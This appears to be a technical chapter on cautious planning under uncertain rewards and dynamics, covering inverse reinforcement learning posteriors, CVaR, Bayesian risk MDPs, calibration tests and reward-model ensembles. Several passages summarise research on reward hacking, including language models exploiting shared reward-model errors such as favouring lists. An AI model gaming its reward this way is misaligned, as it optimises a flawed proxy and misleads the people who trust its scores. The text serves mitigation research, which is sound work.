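Reward models for language models also have an arbitrary zero when people compare answers instead of scoring them, because adding a constant to every answer's reward for a given prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore measures the uncertainty of an answer's reward relative to a reference point. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) trains a language model to do well under the worst of several reward models, measuring each score relative to the answers of a baseline model.

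Barla and colleagues also set a zero point for each model in their ensemble before taking the lowest reward. For each prompt, they subtract the average reward the model gives to answers outside its own share of the training data. Without a step like this, a model that happened to give low rewards to all answers for a prompt could determine the minimum every time, leaving the other models with no influence.

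A reference policy can also help correct a written reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a policy on the written reward and collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a safe reference policy. The method then changes the reward only for steps that the written reward scored too highly.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build the reference policy into the set of possible rewards. The true reward may be any function that has a correlation of r with the written one on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Every candidate also has the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, which fixes both the zero and the scale. With a standard deviation of 1, they prove that a new policy improves on the reference policy by at least

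r m − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the new policy's average written reward, with the reward shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancies are from the reference policy's. For the reference policy, m and χ² are both 0, so the bound is 0.

Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy has m = 0.5. If χ² is 0.5, the lower bound on improvement is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the policy earns the same written reward by moving further from the reference policy, so that χ² is 1.25, the bound falls to 0.4 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, and a cautious robot would keep the reference policy.

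In experiments on five environments, this approach achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalised distance from the reference policy but treated a single written reward as correct. The correlation doesn't limit rewards in states the reference policy never visits, so they can be arbitrarily bad. A robot that plans for the worst case must avoid those states, even if one contains the pot of gold. Liu and colleagues also give a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which lets designers rule out some of these extreme cases and see which features the worst-case reward penalises.

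## Adding chance outcomes and unknown dynamics

Every value in the table of samples is an average over accidents such as slipping wheels, so a cautious rule applied to the table protects the robot against a wrong reward but not against the accidents themselves. Computing these averages also requires the probability of each accident, which the designers often don't know.

### Two gambles with the same odds

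Suppose the robot can choose between two actions. The first is a known fair gamble that yields +10 or −10 with equal probability each time. The second yields the same amount every time, but the designers don't know whether that amount is +10 or −10 and consider both equally likely. For a single run, the designers would give both actions the same odds of yielding +10 or −10.

Under a posterior over action values, the fair gamble has a value of exactly 0 for every hypothesis, so it has no spread and gets no deviation penalty. The second action is worth 10 or −10 depending on the hypothesis, so the penalty with k = 1 lowers its score to −10. A robot using this penalty would prefer the fair gamble to a certain loss of 0.01, even if the gamble's stakes were 10,000.

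The variance of the return G splits into two parts, where h stands for the unknown hypothesis:

Var(G) = E[Var(G | h)] + Var(E[G | h])

The first part is the chance variance, averaged over the hypotheses. The second is the variance of the mean return across hypotheses. The table also includes a gamble with unknown odds, which has both kinds of variance. It wins 10 with probability 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other, and otherwise loses 10.

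| Action | Mean under each hypothesis | Average chance variance | Variance of the mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fair gamble | 0, 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fixed but unknown reward | 10, −10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble with unknown odds | 6, −6 | 64 | 36 | 100 |

More evidence can remove only the variance of the mean. If the designers learn the odds of the third action, they will know whether its mean is 6 or −6, but the variance of 64 due to chance will remain.

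Applying a risk-averse utility to the return itself gives all three actions the same score, −4.3 for entropic risk with τ = 10. The rule of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, which counts only disagreement between hypotheses, scores them 0, −4.3 and −1.7. They prefer this rule because they regard the system in applications such as autonomous driving as nearly deterministic, and most of the uncertainty as missing information. Their test of the rule on an option-pricing task is hard to interpret, because the mildest of three risk-averse settings behaved too cautiously while the two stronger ones behaved much like an ordinary risk-neutral method.

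### Sampling models of the dynamics

The same split applies when the designers are unsure about the dynamics. At the fork, driving straight is worth 7 if the robot gets through the grass and −2 if it bogs down for good. If p is the probability that it bogs down, the action value is 7 − 9p. Suppose the designers start with a uniform prior for p and have records of 18 crossings, in one of which the robot bogged down. The posterior mean of p is then 0.10, the same as it would be if the robot had bogged down in 19 of 198 crossings.

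| Recorded crossings | Mean action value | Average chance variance | Variance of the mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6.1 | 6.94 | 0.35 | 7.29 |
| 198 | 6.1 | 7.25 | 0.04 | 7.29 |

The extra data cut the standard deviation of the action value from 0.59 to 0.19, but the total variance did not change.

A route with many uncertain steps has no such simple formula, so designers sample whole models instead. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, use this procedure:

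```
for i = 1 to N:
    draw transition probabilities P_i and a reward r_i from the posterior
    Q_i = action values of the current policy π under P_i and r_i
mean(s, a)   = average of Q_1(s, a), …, Q_N(s, a)
spread(s, a) = standard deviation of the same values
```

Because the procedure evaluates the same policy under every model, it avoids the error that made the fork with two exits look safe. If the reward comes from demonstrations, the designers should infer it separately for each sampled model of the dynamics. A driver who takes the track may dislike grass or may know that vehicles get stuck in it. A robot that assumes both explanations in full counts the same evidence twice.

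Luis and colleagues also derive a Bellman equation for the variance itself, which passes uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones. It is exact if errors in different states are independent and no state repeats within a run. An older version gives only an upper bound, because it counts some of the chance variation as missing knowledge. In a small example with four possible models, the older bound was 21.3 and the true variance 15.7. A cautious robot using the bound would subtract too much from its value estimates. But with neural networks, Luis and colleagues went back to an upper bound, because the more exact signal was too small to train on reliably.

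Unknown dynamics are harder to plan for than unknown rewards. A risk-neutral robot that will learn nothing more can replace an uncertain reward with its mean, but it can't always do this with transition probabilities. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A process earns 1 per step and continues with probability X, where X is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, its value is 1/(1 − X/2), which averages 1.39. Replacing X with its mean of 0.5 gives 1.33. The two differ because the same unknown probability applies at every step, so its effects compound.

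The linear program for the mean and CVaR no longer works either. It relied on each policy having one set of occupancies, but those occupancies now depend on the model. Even finding the single policy with the best average return over several fixed models is NP-hard.

### A bonus for exploring or a penalty for caution

Luis and colleagues choose the policy that maximises

mean + λ × spread

A positive λ raises the score of uncertain actions, which makes the robot explore, while a negative λ lowers it and makes the robot cautious. After 18 crossings, driving straight has a mean of 6.1 and a spread of 0.59. With λ = 1 its score is 6.7, so the robot tries the grass. With λ = −1 its score is 5.5, so the robot takes the track, which scores 6.2.

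The exploration bonus can be very effective where mistakes do no lasting harm. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a distant reward, with a small penalty for every step towards it. Agents with a bonus based on the variance of the action values found the reward sooner than an agent that acted on one random model at a time, and the bonus based on the exact variance worked best.

A bonus should include only the variance of the mean. The total standard deviation for the grass is 2.7, so a bonus based on it would give the grass a score of 8.8 after both 18 and 198 crossings. In *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023) criticize methods that seek out chance variation because an agent using them keeps returning to risky states without learning anything.

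Like Thompson sampling, the bonus helps only if trying an action reveals what the robot doesn't know. When the reward is inferred from demonstrations, the robot can learn about the dynamics by acting but not about the reward, so only uncertainty about the dynamics justifies a bonus.

### The risk-averse Bellman equation

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, study a cautious way to plan with a posterior over models, called a Bayesian risk Markov decision process. It puts a risk measure ρ inside the Bellman equation:

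V(s) = max over a of ρ( r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] )

The expectation E averages over chance outcomes within one model, and ρ then compares these averages across the posterior. The rule is therefore risk-averse about model uncertainty but risk-neutral about chance outcomes, so the known fair gamble would still score 0.

For CVaR, Wang and Zhou proved that this value tends to underestimate the true value of a policy, by an amount that shrinks as data accumulate. The average shortfall added at one state is roughly

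γcσ/√n

where n is the number of recorded transitions from that state under the policy, σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, and c depends on the risk level. It is 1.75 for the worst 10% of the posterior and 2.67 for the worst 1%. Shortfalls at later states add to this after discounting.

In the grass example, the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so σ is 3. With α = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.9 × 1.75 × 3/√n, which is 0.47 after 100 crossings and 0.24 after 400. These shortfalls are averages over possible datasets. After 100 crossings, the random error has a standard deviation of 0.27, so about one dataset in 25 would still give a value that is too high.

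The proof assumes known rewards, a finite number of states and a steady supply of data for every state the policy visits. It doesn't apply to an ambiguity that more data cannot resolve, such as potential shaping.

Although the equation contains CVaR, its solution isn't the CVaR of the policy's return over the posterior, because the recursion draws a new model at every step, whereas the real ground stays the same throughout a run. Benyamine and colleagues asked which risk measures would give the same answer either way, considering those that depend only on the distribution of values and never fall when every value rises. Only the worst case and the best case satisfy the Bellman equation if the model stays fixed, while the mean also satisfies it if the model changes at every step.

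CVaR fails because such a measure would have to give two independent risks a combined score equal to the sum of their separate scores, and the two independent shortcuts scored −80 separately but −35 together. Entropic risk fails because discounting rescales later values, which changes the degree of risk aversion applied to them. Designers who want to optimize the CVaR of the whole return must therefore add information to the state or search over policies directly.

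### Changing the risk level as the agent learns

Wang and Zhou tested the recursion on Frozen Lake, a game on a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with four holes. They varied the chance of escaping from a hole on each attempt and measured how much reward the agent lost while learning. Of the four settings they compared, planning for the worst 1% of the posterior lost the least reward when the chance of escape was 0.1. Planning for the worst 10% did best at 0.2, and planning for the worst 20% did best at 0.6 and 0.8. Planning for the worst 1% took 253 seconds on average, compared with 34 seconds for the worst 10%, and was only slightly better even in the most dangerous version.

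The best level also depended on how long the agent would keep learning. In a simpler problem with ten actions, planning for the worst 10% lost the least reward early on but the most by the end, because the agent avoided actions it had not tried enough.

Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, therefore change the level over time. They replace CVaR with a quantile q of the posterior. A q below 0.5 acts as a penalty for uncertainty, and a q above 0.5 acts as a bonus. In planning round k, each action's level is

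q = max(q_min, 1 − δ v ln(2k)/√k)

where v is the number of times the agent has tried the action divided by the average for all actions, δ sets the strength of the caution, and q_min is the lowest level allowed. With δ = 1 and q_min = 0.2, an action of average experience has q = 0.20 in round 10, 0.47 in round 100 and 0.76 in round 1,000.

Song and colleagues first tested the schedule on a chain of states with a small reward at the start and a large one at the far end. With ten states, agents with q fixed at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 stayed near the start, while the agent with a changing q learned to reach the far end. They then used a version of Frozen Lake with a shortcut that led into a hole 70% or 90% of the time. The agent with a changing q again lost less reward than an agent acting on one random model. Among the agents with a fixed q, those using 0.3 generally did better than those using 0.5,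 but those using 0.1 sometimes did worse than those using 0.3.

The schedule is risky where mistakes can't be undone, because it becomes optimistic soonest about the actions the agent has tried least. With the same settings, an action tried a quarter as often as average already has q = 0.76 in round 10. A safety-critical robot could keep only the cautious part of the schedule by capping q at 0.5, but it would lose the exploration that made the method succeed on the chain.

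Song and colleagues also show how cautious each step must be for their proof to guarantee the value of a whole policy. To be 90% sure that a policy is worth at least its calculated value in all 16 states of a small grid, the proof needs q = 1 − 0.9^(1/16), or about 0.007, at every step. A larger q may also be enough, but this requirement helps explain why guarantees of this kind tend to produce very cautious policies.

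### One measure of risk or two

In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023) argue that a robot should avoid a bad outcome whether it comes from chance or from an inaccurate model. Their method, 1R2R, learns only from recorded data. It trains an ensemble of models, draws several possible next states from them at each simulated step, and gives more weight to the worst ones. Bad next states can come from noise within a model or from disagreement between models, so one risk measure covers both.

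If both sources of uncertainty are Gaussian, with standard deviations σ_A for chance and σ_E for disagreement between the models, the penalty is proportional to √(σ_A² + σ_E²). A joint measure is therefore least sensitive to disagreement between the models where outcomes are already noisy. With α = 0.1, raising σ_E from 0 to 3 adds only 0.8 to the penalty when σ_A = 10, but 5.3 when the action has no chance noise.

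Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on currency trading and simulated HIV treatment. The table gives scores on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. RAMBO, an earlier method, is pessimistic about the model but risk-neutral about chance outcomes. CODAC uses one technique for gaps in the data and another for chance outcomes.

| Method | Currency, worst 10% of runs | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% of runs | HIV, average |
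|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R with a single model (chance only) | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| RAMBO (model only) | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CODAC (both, separately) | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |

In currency trading, nearly all the protection came from caution about chance outcomes. In HIV treatment, caution about the model alone did almost as well as 1R2R, which handles both risks jointly. The best argument for 1R2R is that it did well on both tasks without anyone having to know which kind of risk mattered. The comparison with CODAC is weaker evidence, because the two methods differ in much more than how they combine the risks. 1R2R also did poorly on some robot-walking data that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. In one such case, it scored 10.8 in the worst 10% of runs, while a risk-neutral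 method scored 60.2.

Malekzadeh and colleagues also favour a combined estimate. They argue that estimating the two uncertainties separately and adding them leads to too much risk-taking, because only one of them shrinks during learning. Their method computes a single variance and subtracts it from the mean. It earned more reward than three alternatives on two Atari games and a driving simulator, and the alternative that left out chance did especially badly at driving. But exploration methods usually add a bonus for uncertainty, so subtracting the variance may explain some of the improvement.

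Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, argue for separate settings to control how much of the bad tail of outcomes counts and how many models count as plausible. Instead of a posterior, they use the set of all models whose likelihood is at least a chosen fraction of the best model's. If that fraction is 0.05 and a car has crossed a hazard five times without crashing, any crash probability up to 45% is still plausible. After 50 safe crossings, the limit is 6%.

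They tested this on a small driving task. A short route through three hazardous cells was better on average than a safe detour, but ended in a crash on about 27% of drives. An agent that maximised the average under the best-fitting model always took the short route. An agent that applied CVaR to the best-fitting model also took it when the data contained few observations of the hazard. Until the data include a crash, the best-fitting model assigns crashes zero probability, so CVaR gives the agent no reason to avoid the route. The agent that also considered the other plausible models never crashed, regardless of the amount of data.

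The comparison leaves out an agent that is averse to uncertainty about the model but neutral toward chance outcomes. With enough data, this agent would learn the true crash probability and take the short route, because that route is better on average. The Bayesian risk recursion has the same weakness, since its caution fades as uncertainty about the model shrinks.

### A rule for safety work

Designers of safety-critical systems should keep the two kinds of risk separate and set a level for each. The main reason is that they don't trust the two sets of probabilities equally. The odds of a well-measured gamble are reliable, while the probability of a reward hypothesis may come mostly from the prior. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses a two-layer objective of this kind, which designers can estimate by simulation:

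```
for each sampled pair of dynamics P_i and reward r_i:
    run policy π many times with P_i and r_i held fixed
    c_i = inner risk measure over the returns of those runs
score(π) = outer risk measure over c_1, …, c_N
```

The outer measure should reflect how much the designers distrust the posterior, and CVaR is a sensible default. CVaR is also reasonable for the inner measure if an engineer wrote the reward in minutes or dollars. If the reward was inferred from demonstrations, the mean is a better inner measure because the reward already includes the demonstrator's attitude to chance.

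Using the mean would still allow the known fair gamble, so the designers also need to limit the probability of irreversible harm directly. Suppose they accept the grass only if they are 95% sure that the robot bogs down on fewer than 15% of crossings. After 18 recorded crossings, there is a 20% chance that the true rate is above 15%, so the robot must take the track. After 198 crossings, that chance is about 2%, so the robot may cross the grass. A limit on the average probability would treat both cases the same, because that average is 10% in each.

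Keeping the risks separate also shows what to do when an action fails the test. If it fails under only some of the sampled models, collecting more data or asking an expert may settle whether it is acceptable. Any extra crossings to collect data should be made where bogging does no lasting harm, such as a test field with a winch at hand. If the action fails under nearly every model, more data is unlikely to help, and the robot needs another route or better tyres. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) describes earlier work that estimated both kinds of uncertainty to decide when to defer treatment.

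## Checking the posterior and recognising failure

A cautious robot avoids only actions with low or uncertain values under its posterior, so it will take a dangerous route if the posterior wrongly gives that route a high value with little uncertainty.

The gridworld with one unknown tile shows how easily this can happen. Subtracting two standard deviations from each reward lowered the value of going up through the tile from 8.0 to 2.7, so the agent went around. If a faulty inference method had halved every standard deviation, going up would have scored about 5.35. Going around was worth 5.2 before any penalty, so the agent would have gone up through the tile, even though its rule and mean rewards had not changed.

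Designers can look for such errors by checking interval coverage on tasks with known rewards, comparing the posterior with long sampling runs, testing how well it predicts held-out expert actions, and varying the prior and the risk level.

### Interval coverage on tasks with known rewards

To check the posterior's calibration, the designers draw a reward from the prior, simulate a demonstrator who acts on it, and run the inference method on the demonstrations. They repeat this over many tasks and record how often the true reward lies inside the method's 90% interval, which should be about 90% of the time. If a Gaussian posterior has the right centre but half the right standard deviation, the interval will contain the true reward only 59% of the time.

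Bajgar and colleagues ran this test on their 100 random grids. They also checked the intervals for the expert's action probabilities, and the average log density that each posterior gave to the true reward.

| Method | True reward in 90% interval | Action probabilities in 90% interval | Log density of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 |
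| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 |

QVIRL's intervals were about as wide as they should be. AVRIL's coverage matches that of a correctly centred Gaussian with a standard deviation 43% of the correct size. Some of the shortfall comes from AVRIL's means, which were too close to the prior. ValueWalk's coverage was three standard errors below 90%, although it samples the posterior without assuming a shape. This is possibly because the test made the highest-reward states terminal, while the prior treated all states alike.

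The simulated demonstrators followed the assumed model exactly, with the same β the methods used. The test therefore shows that QVIRL computes its posterior well, but it can't show whether real drivers behave like the model.

A method that ignored the demonstrations and always returned the prior would learn nothing but still have exactly 90% coverage. Log density detects this because it also favours narrow intervals. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) analyses the general problem that the quantity tested determines which faulty posteriors pass. A designer choosing between two routes should test the difference between their values, since the interval for each reward can be correct while the correlations between rewards are wrong.

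Coverage averaged over all states can hide a failure where caution matters most. Suppose the expert visited 25 of 64 states, and the intervals cover 98% of the true rewards there but only 85% elsewhere, so that overall coverage is 90%. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), which estimates the effects of experimental factors, found lower coverage for the factors that its method had missed. The method's narrower intervals could also fail where its 95% intervals did not, because the prior pulled weak effects towards zero. Designers should therefore report coverage separately for visited and unvisited states, and test several interval widths.

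A more detailed version of the test counts how many posterior samples fall below each true value. If the posterior is right, every count is equally likely. If it is too narrow, the true value often lies below or above nearly all the samples, so the counts pile up at both ends, whereas if it is too wide, the counts cluster in the middle. If the counts are mostly low, the method overestimates rewards, which is the dangerous error for a robot. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) plots these counts with 95% bands for chance variation and also measures coverage at 20 levels between 0.5% and 99.5%.

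### Comparison with long sampling runs

On a small task, the designers can run a slow sampler long enough to approximate the exact posterior, and compare the faster method with it. They first have to check the sampler. In the ValueWalk experiments on a nine-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues used a statistic called R̂, which compares variation between separate runs with variation within each run and approaches 1 when the runs agree. R̂ was at most 1.01 for every reward. They also drew a million samples with PolicyWalk and, using a statistical test, found no significant difference between the two methods for any of the nine rewards.

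This kind of comparison exposed AVRIL's collapsed uncertainty. In a similar nine-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues set λ, which ties AVRIL's rewards to its action values, to 0.2. AVRIL's standard deviation was then below 0.2 in five states, where the reference samples put it between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 pushed the standard deviation below 0.001 in eight states, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. Designers can check for this problem without a reference sampler by changing such a setting slightly. If the reported uncertainty changes by orders of magnitude, it does not come from the demonstrations.

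The comparison is more sensitive than a coverage test because it shows the whole shape of the posterior, including its tails. It can't detect a wrong prior or a wrong model of the demonstrator, since both methods use the same ones. A good match on nine states also doesn't guarantee a good match on a large map, where a neural network has to extrapolate.

### Predicting held-out expert actions

For larger tasks, the designers can hold out some demonstrations and measure the probability that the posterior assigns to the expert's actions in them. This is the only one of the four checks that compares the model with a real demonstrator's behaviour.

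With more demonstrations, the predictions should become more accurate and more certain. In three simulated control tasks, Bajgar and colleagues found this pattern for ValueWalk on 100 held-out trajectories. AVRIL's predictions tended to become less certain with more data, which suggests it had overfitted the first few demonstrations. On the lunar lander task, AVRIL's average log probability started at about −10, while guessing among the four actions would have given −1.4.

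Good performance doesn't guarantee good predictions. In Space Invaders, QVIRL averaged 701 points, close to the 740 scored by IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a single set of action values. QVIRL's average log probability for held-out actions was −5.2, better than IQ-Learn's −9.0. But guessing uniformly at random among the 18 actions an Atari joystick allows would give −2.9. If the reported figures are averages per action, as their size suggests, QVIRL was often confident about the wrong action. Designers should include random guessing in such comparisons.

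A model can predict actions well and still estimate its uncertainty badly. In the nine-state grid, AVRIL's action predictions were consistent with the data even though its standard deviations had collapsed. Testing on held-out actions also can't detect errors in the common level of the action values or in the reward for terrain that the expert never approaches.

### Changing the prior and the risk level

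The last check is to repeat the inference with other reasonable priors, and the planning with other risk levels, and see whether the robot's choice changes. At the fork, suppose the grass reward is either −2 or −6, the track is worth 6.2, and one driver with β = 1 has taken the track. The table gives the value of driving straight for a risk-neutral robot and for one that uses CVaR with α = 0.5.

| Prior probability of −6 | Posterior probability | Mean | CVaR | Risk-neutral choice | Cautious choice |
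|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 4.0 | 3.0 | Track | Track |
| 10% | 26% | 6.0 | 5.0 | Track | Track |
| 5% | 14% | 6.4 | 5.9 | Straight | Track |
| 2% | 6% | 6.8 | 6.5 | Straight | Straight |

If the designers can't rule out a prior of 2%, the choice depends on their assumptions more than on the single demonstration, and they need more evidence. If the robot takes the track under every prior they consider reasonable, they don't need to settle which one is right. But the check can't reveal an error that all the priors share, and none of these priors includes a reward of −100.

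### A wrong rationality coefficient

Several errors can produce a confident but wrong posterior, and each leaves different signs. One is a wrong value of β.

Behaviour alone does not determine β. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the ambiguity in competitive games, where a careful player with little at stake behaves just like a careless player with a lot at stake. For a single noisily rational expert, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that assuming a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. If the true β is 1 and the designers assume 3, the inferred rewards are a third of their true size but the predictions fit equally well, so the error can't be detected from held-out actions.

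The error does more damage when the prior fixes some of the rewards, because the scale can no longer adjust. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to grass rewards of −2 and −6, the true reward is −6, and a driver with β = 1 crosses the grass by mistake, which happens on 4% of trips. If the robot assumes the correct β, its posterior probability of −6 falls to 5%. Driving straight then has a CVaR of 4.9 at α = 0.1, so the cautious robot still takes the track. If it assumes β = 3, the probability of −6 falls to 0.007% and the CVaR is 7.0, so a single mistake by the driver is enough to make the robot drive through the grass.

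The sign to look for is a few expert actions with almost zero probability under the model. A driver with β = 3 and a grass reward of −6 would cross the grass only about once in 15,000 trips. One remedy is to treat β as unknown too. If the designers give β = 1 and β = 3 equal prior probability, the CVaR of driving straight is 6.0, just low enough for the robot to take the track.

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL's sensitivity to β with four kinds of simulated expert, ranging from random to optimal. They trained QVIRL on each expert's demonstrations with each of the four values of β, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They compared the probabilities that the learner and the expert gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when β was set for a less rational expert than the real one. With more data, using the correct value mattered more, but a slight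 underestimate was still safer than an overestimate. The test measured predictions rather than intervals, so it doesn't show how much a wrong β distorts the uncertainty.

People also differ from the model in ways that no value of β can represent. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to errors of a given size and to wrong parameter values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that inference is stable under some conditions and unstable under others, so a small error in the model of the demonstrator doesn't always mean a small error in the reward.

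Inattention is a common example. A driver who never thinks about noise will drive past houses as if noise did not matter, and a standard model will count this as evidence that it doesn't. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient and asking for new demonstrations in which the person attends to neglected features. If the inferred penalty for noise then moves far outside its earlier interval, that interval was too narrow.

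### Gaussian tails on skewed posteriors

A coverage test may not reveal the weakness of QVIRL's Gaussian when the posterior is skewed. Suppose the reward for a patch of ground is never above 0, and its posterior is exponential with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation has a 90% interval from −2.6 to 0.6, which contains 93% of the exponential distribution. The test would make the Gaussian look slightly too cautious. But the average over the worst 1% is −5.6 under the exponential and only −3.7 under the Gaussian.

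The sign is that the misses fall on one side. In this example, all 7% lie below the interval, where only 5% should. Designers should therefore count low misses separately and test an extreme quantile, such as the lowest 1%. In their nine-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that QVIRL roughly matched the means and variances of the reward posteriors, but many of those posteriors had longer lower tails. They suggest transforming the Gaussian so it can represent skewed and heavy-tailed distributions.

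### Ensembles that share errors

An ensemble's disagreement can reveal only the errors that differ between its members. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) give formulas for both kinds of error. For J models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ,

variance of the average's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

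For four models with σ = 1, the formulas give:

| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent models | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.56 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the models become more alike, their average gets less accurate while their disagreement shrinks. A rule that penalises disagreement therefore becomes less cautious when it should become more cautious. Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another learned model, whose own errors look like errors shared by all four, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

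No calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. If every model gives long answers two points too many, the scores are the same as if long answers really were two points better. Designers need outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact test of correctness, and they need to check that evidence too. When Afrin and Shihab used two models from different families as the outside standard, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

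Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied shared errors in reward models for language models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data but disagreed more once a language model had trained on their scores. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest reward models picked the best of several summaries, their picks beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time for pretraining ensembles, 87% for fine-tuning ensembles and 85% for single reward models.

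The more varied ensembles still shared some errors. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training on the ensemble's average score, about half of the language model's answers were lists, and training on any one of three of the five members had the same effect. Designers can watch for this by comparing simple features of the outputs, such as length and format, with the training data. If the outputs differ greatly from that data, agreement among the reward models is weak evidence of quality.

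Better training labels can also help. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training method turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label. They recommend keeping the annotators' confidence levels and training with a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

### States with no training data

Where there is no evidence about a reward, its uncertainty should stay close to the prior's. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10 and a network outputs 3 for terrain that the demonstrations provide no evidence about, the added confidence comes from extrapolation. QVIRL has this weakness wherever its designers supply no data. Retraining the network from different random starting points can expose the problem, since the estimates for such terrain will often change from run to run.

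Another test is to train a new agent from scratch on the learned reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) calls rewards that are wrongly high outside the training data "reward delusions". The original agent may never find them because the reward model learned from its behaviour, but a new agent explores differently. In a small task, new agents trained on a single learned reward gave inconsistent results, and many earned almost nothing. With an ensemble of five, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The ensemble hardly affected the original agents' performance, so testing only the original agents would have missed the difference.

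### A reward outside the hypothesis class

If no candidate reward is correct, more data narrows the posterior around the candidate that fits best. Suppose dry grass earns −2 and wet grass earns −6, but the designers' model gives all grass the same reward. A driver with β = 1 meets dry grass on 90% of trips and crosses it 69% of the time. On the other trips the grass is wet, and the driver crosses it 4% of the time. The overall crossing rate is 62%, which fits a grass reward of −2.3.

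After 100 trips, the standard deviation of that estimate is about 0.2. With a penalty of two standard deviations, driving straight scores 6.3 and the track 6.2, so the cautious robot also drives straight across wet grass, where doing so is worth only 3.0. A thousand trips would make the robot even more confident. Synthetic tests can't reveal this error if they draw their true rewards from the same faulty class.

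If the reward leaves out a feature that affects the demonstrator's choices, the prediction errors can vary with that feature. For example, the model predicts a crossing rate of 62% in all weather, but the driver's actual rate is 69% in some weather and 4% in other weather. Designers can find such patterns by splitting the held-out data by features missing from the reward, such as rainfall, season or time of day. This works only for features that someone has recorded, so it also helps to ask the demonstrator to explain surprising choices.

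### When the robot is too cautious

A posterior can also be too wide, or the rule that uses it too strict. If the standard deviation is twice the correct size, 90% intervals will contain the truth 99.9% of the time in a coverage test. The remedy is to correct the posterior before changing the risk level, because a milder rule might protect too little where the uncertainty is real.

**Freezing and long detours.** If the posterior passes its tests but the robot hardly moves or takes very long routes, the risk level may be too strict. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and notes that an extreme penalty can favour harm if the harm is certain. For example, with a penalty of three standard deviations, a useful action with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 scores −25, which is lower than the −20 scored by an action that is certain to do harm of that size.

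Liampas tested cautious planning by subtracting the variance, subtracting 100 times the variance, and using the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards. The smaller variance penalty gave the best results on both lost reward and variance. Designers can repeat this comparison on their own tasks by plotting the mean and worst-case returns for each risk level. If a stricter level lowers the mean without improving the worst case on fresh samples, they should relax it. It also helps to give the robot a safe, useful fallback, since a robot with no good alternative has little reason to move.

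A worst-case planner avoids unfamiliar benefits, such as a pot of gold, as well as unfamiliar hazards. To find the benefits it misses, designers can list the options that the planner rejects despite a high mean value. They can then ask someone about the few that offer the largest gains, or give the mean more weight where a mistake would do little damage.

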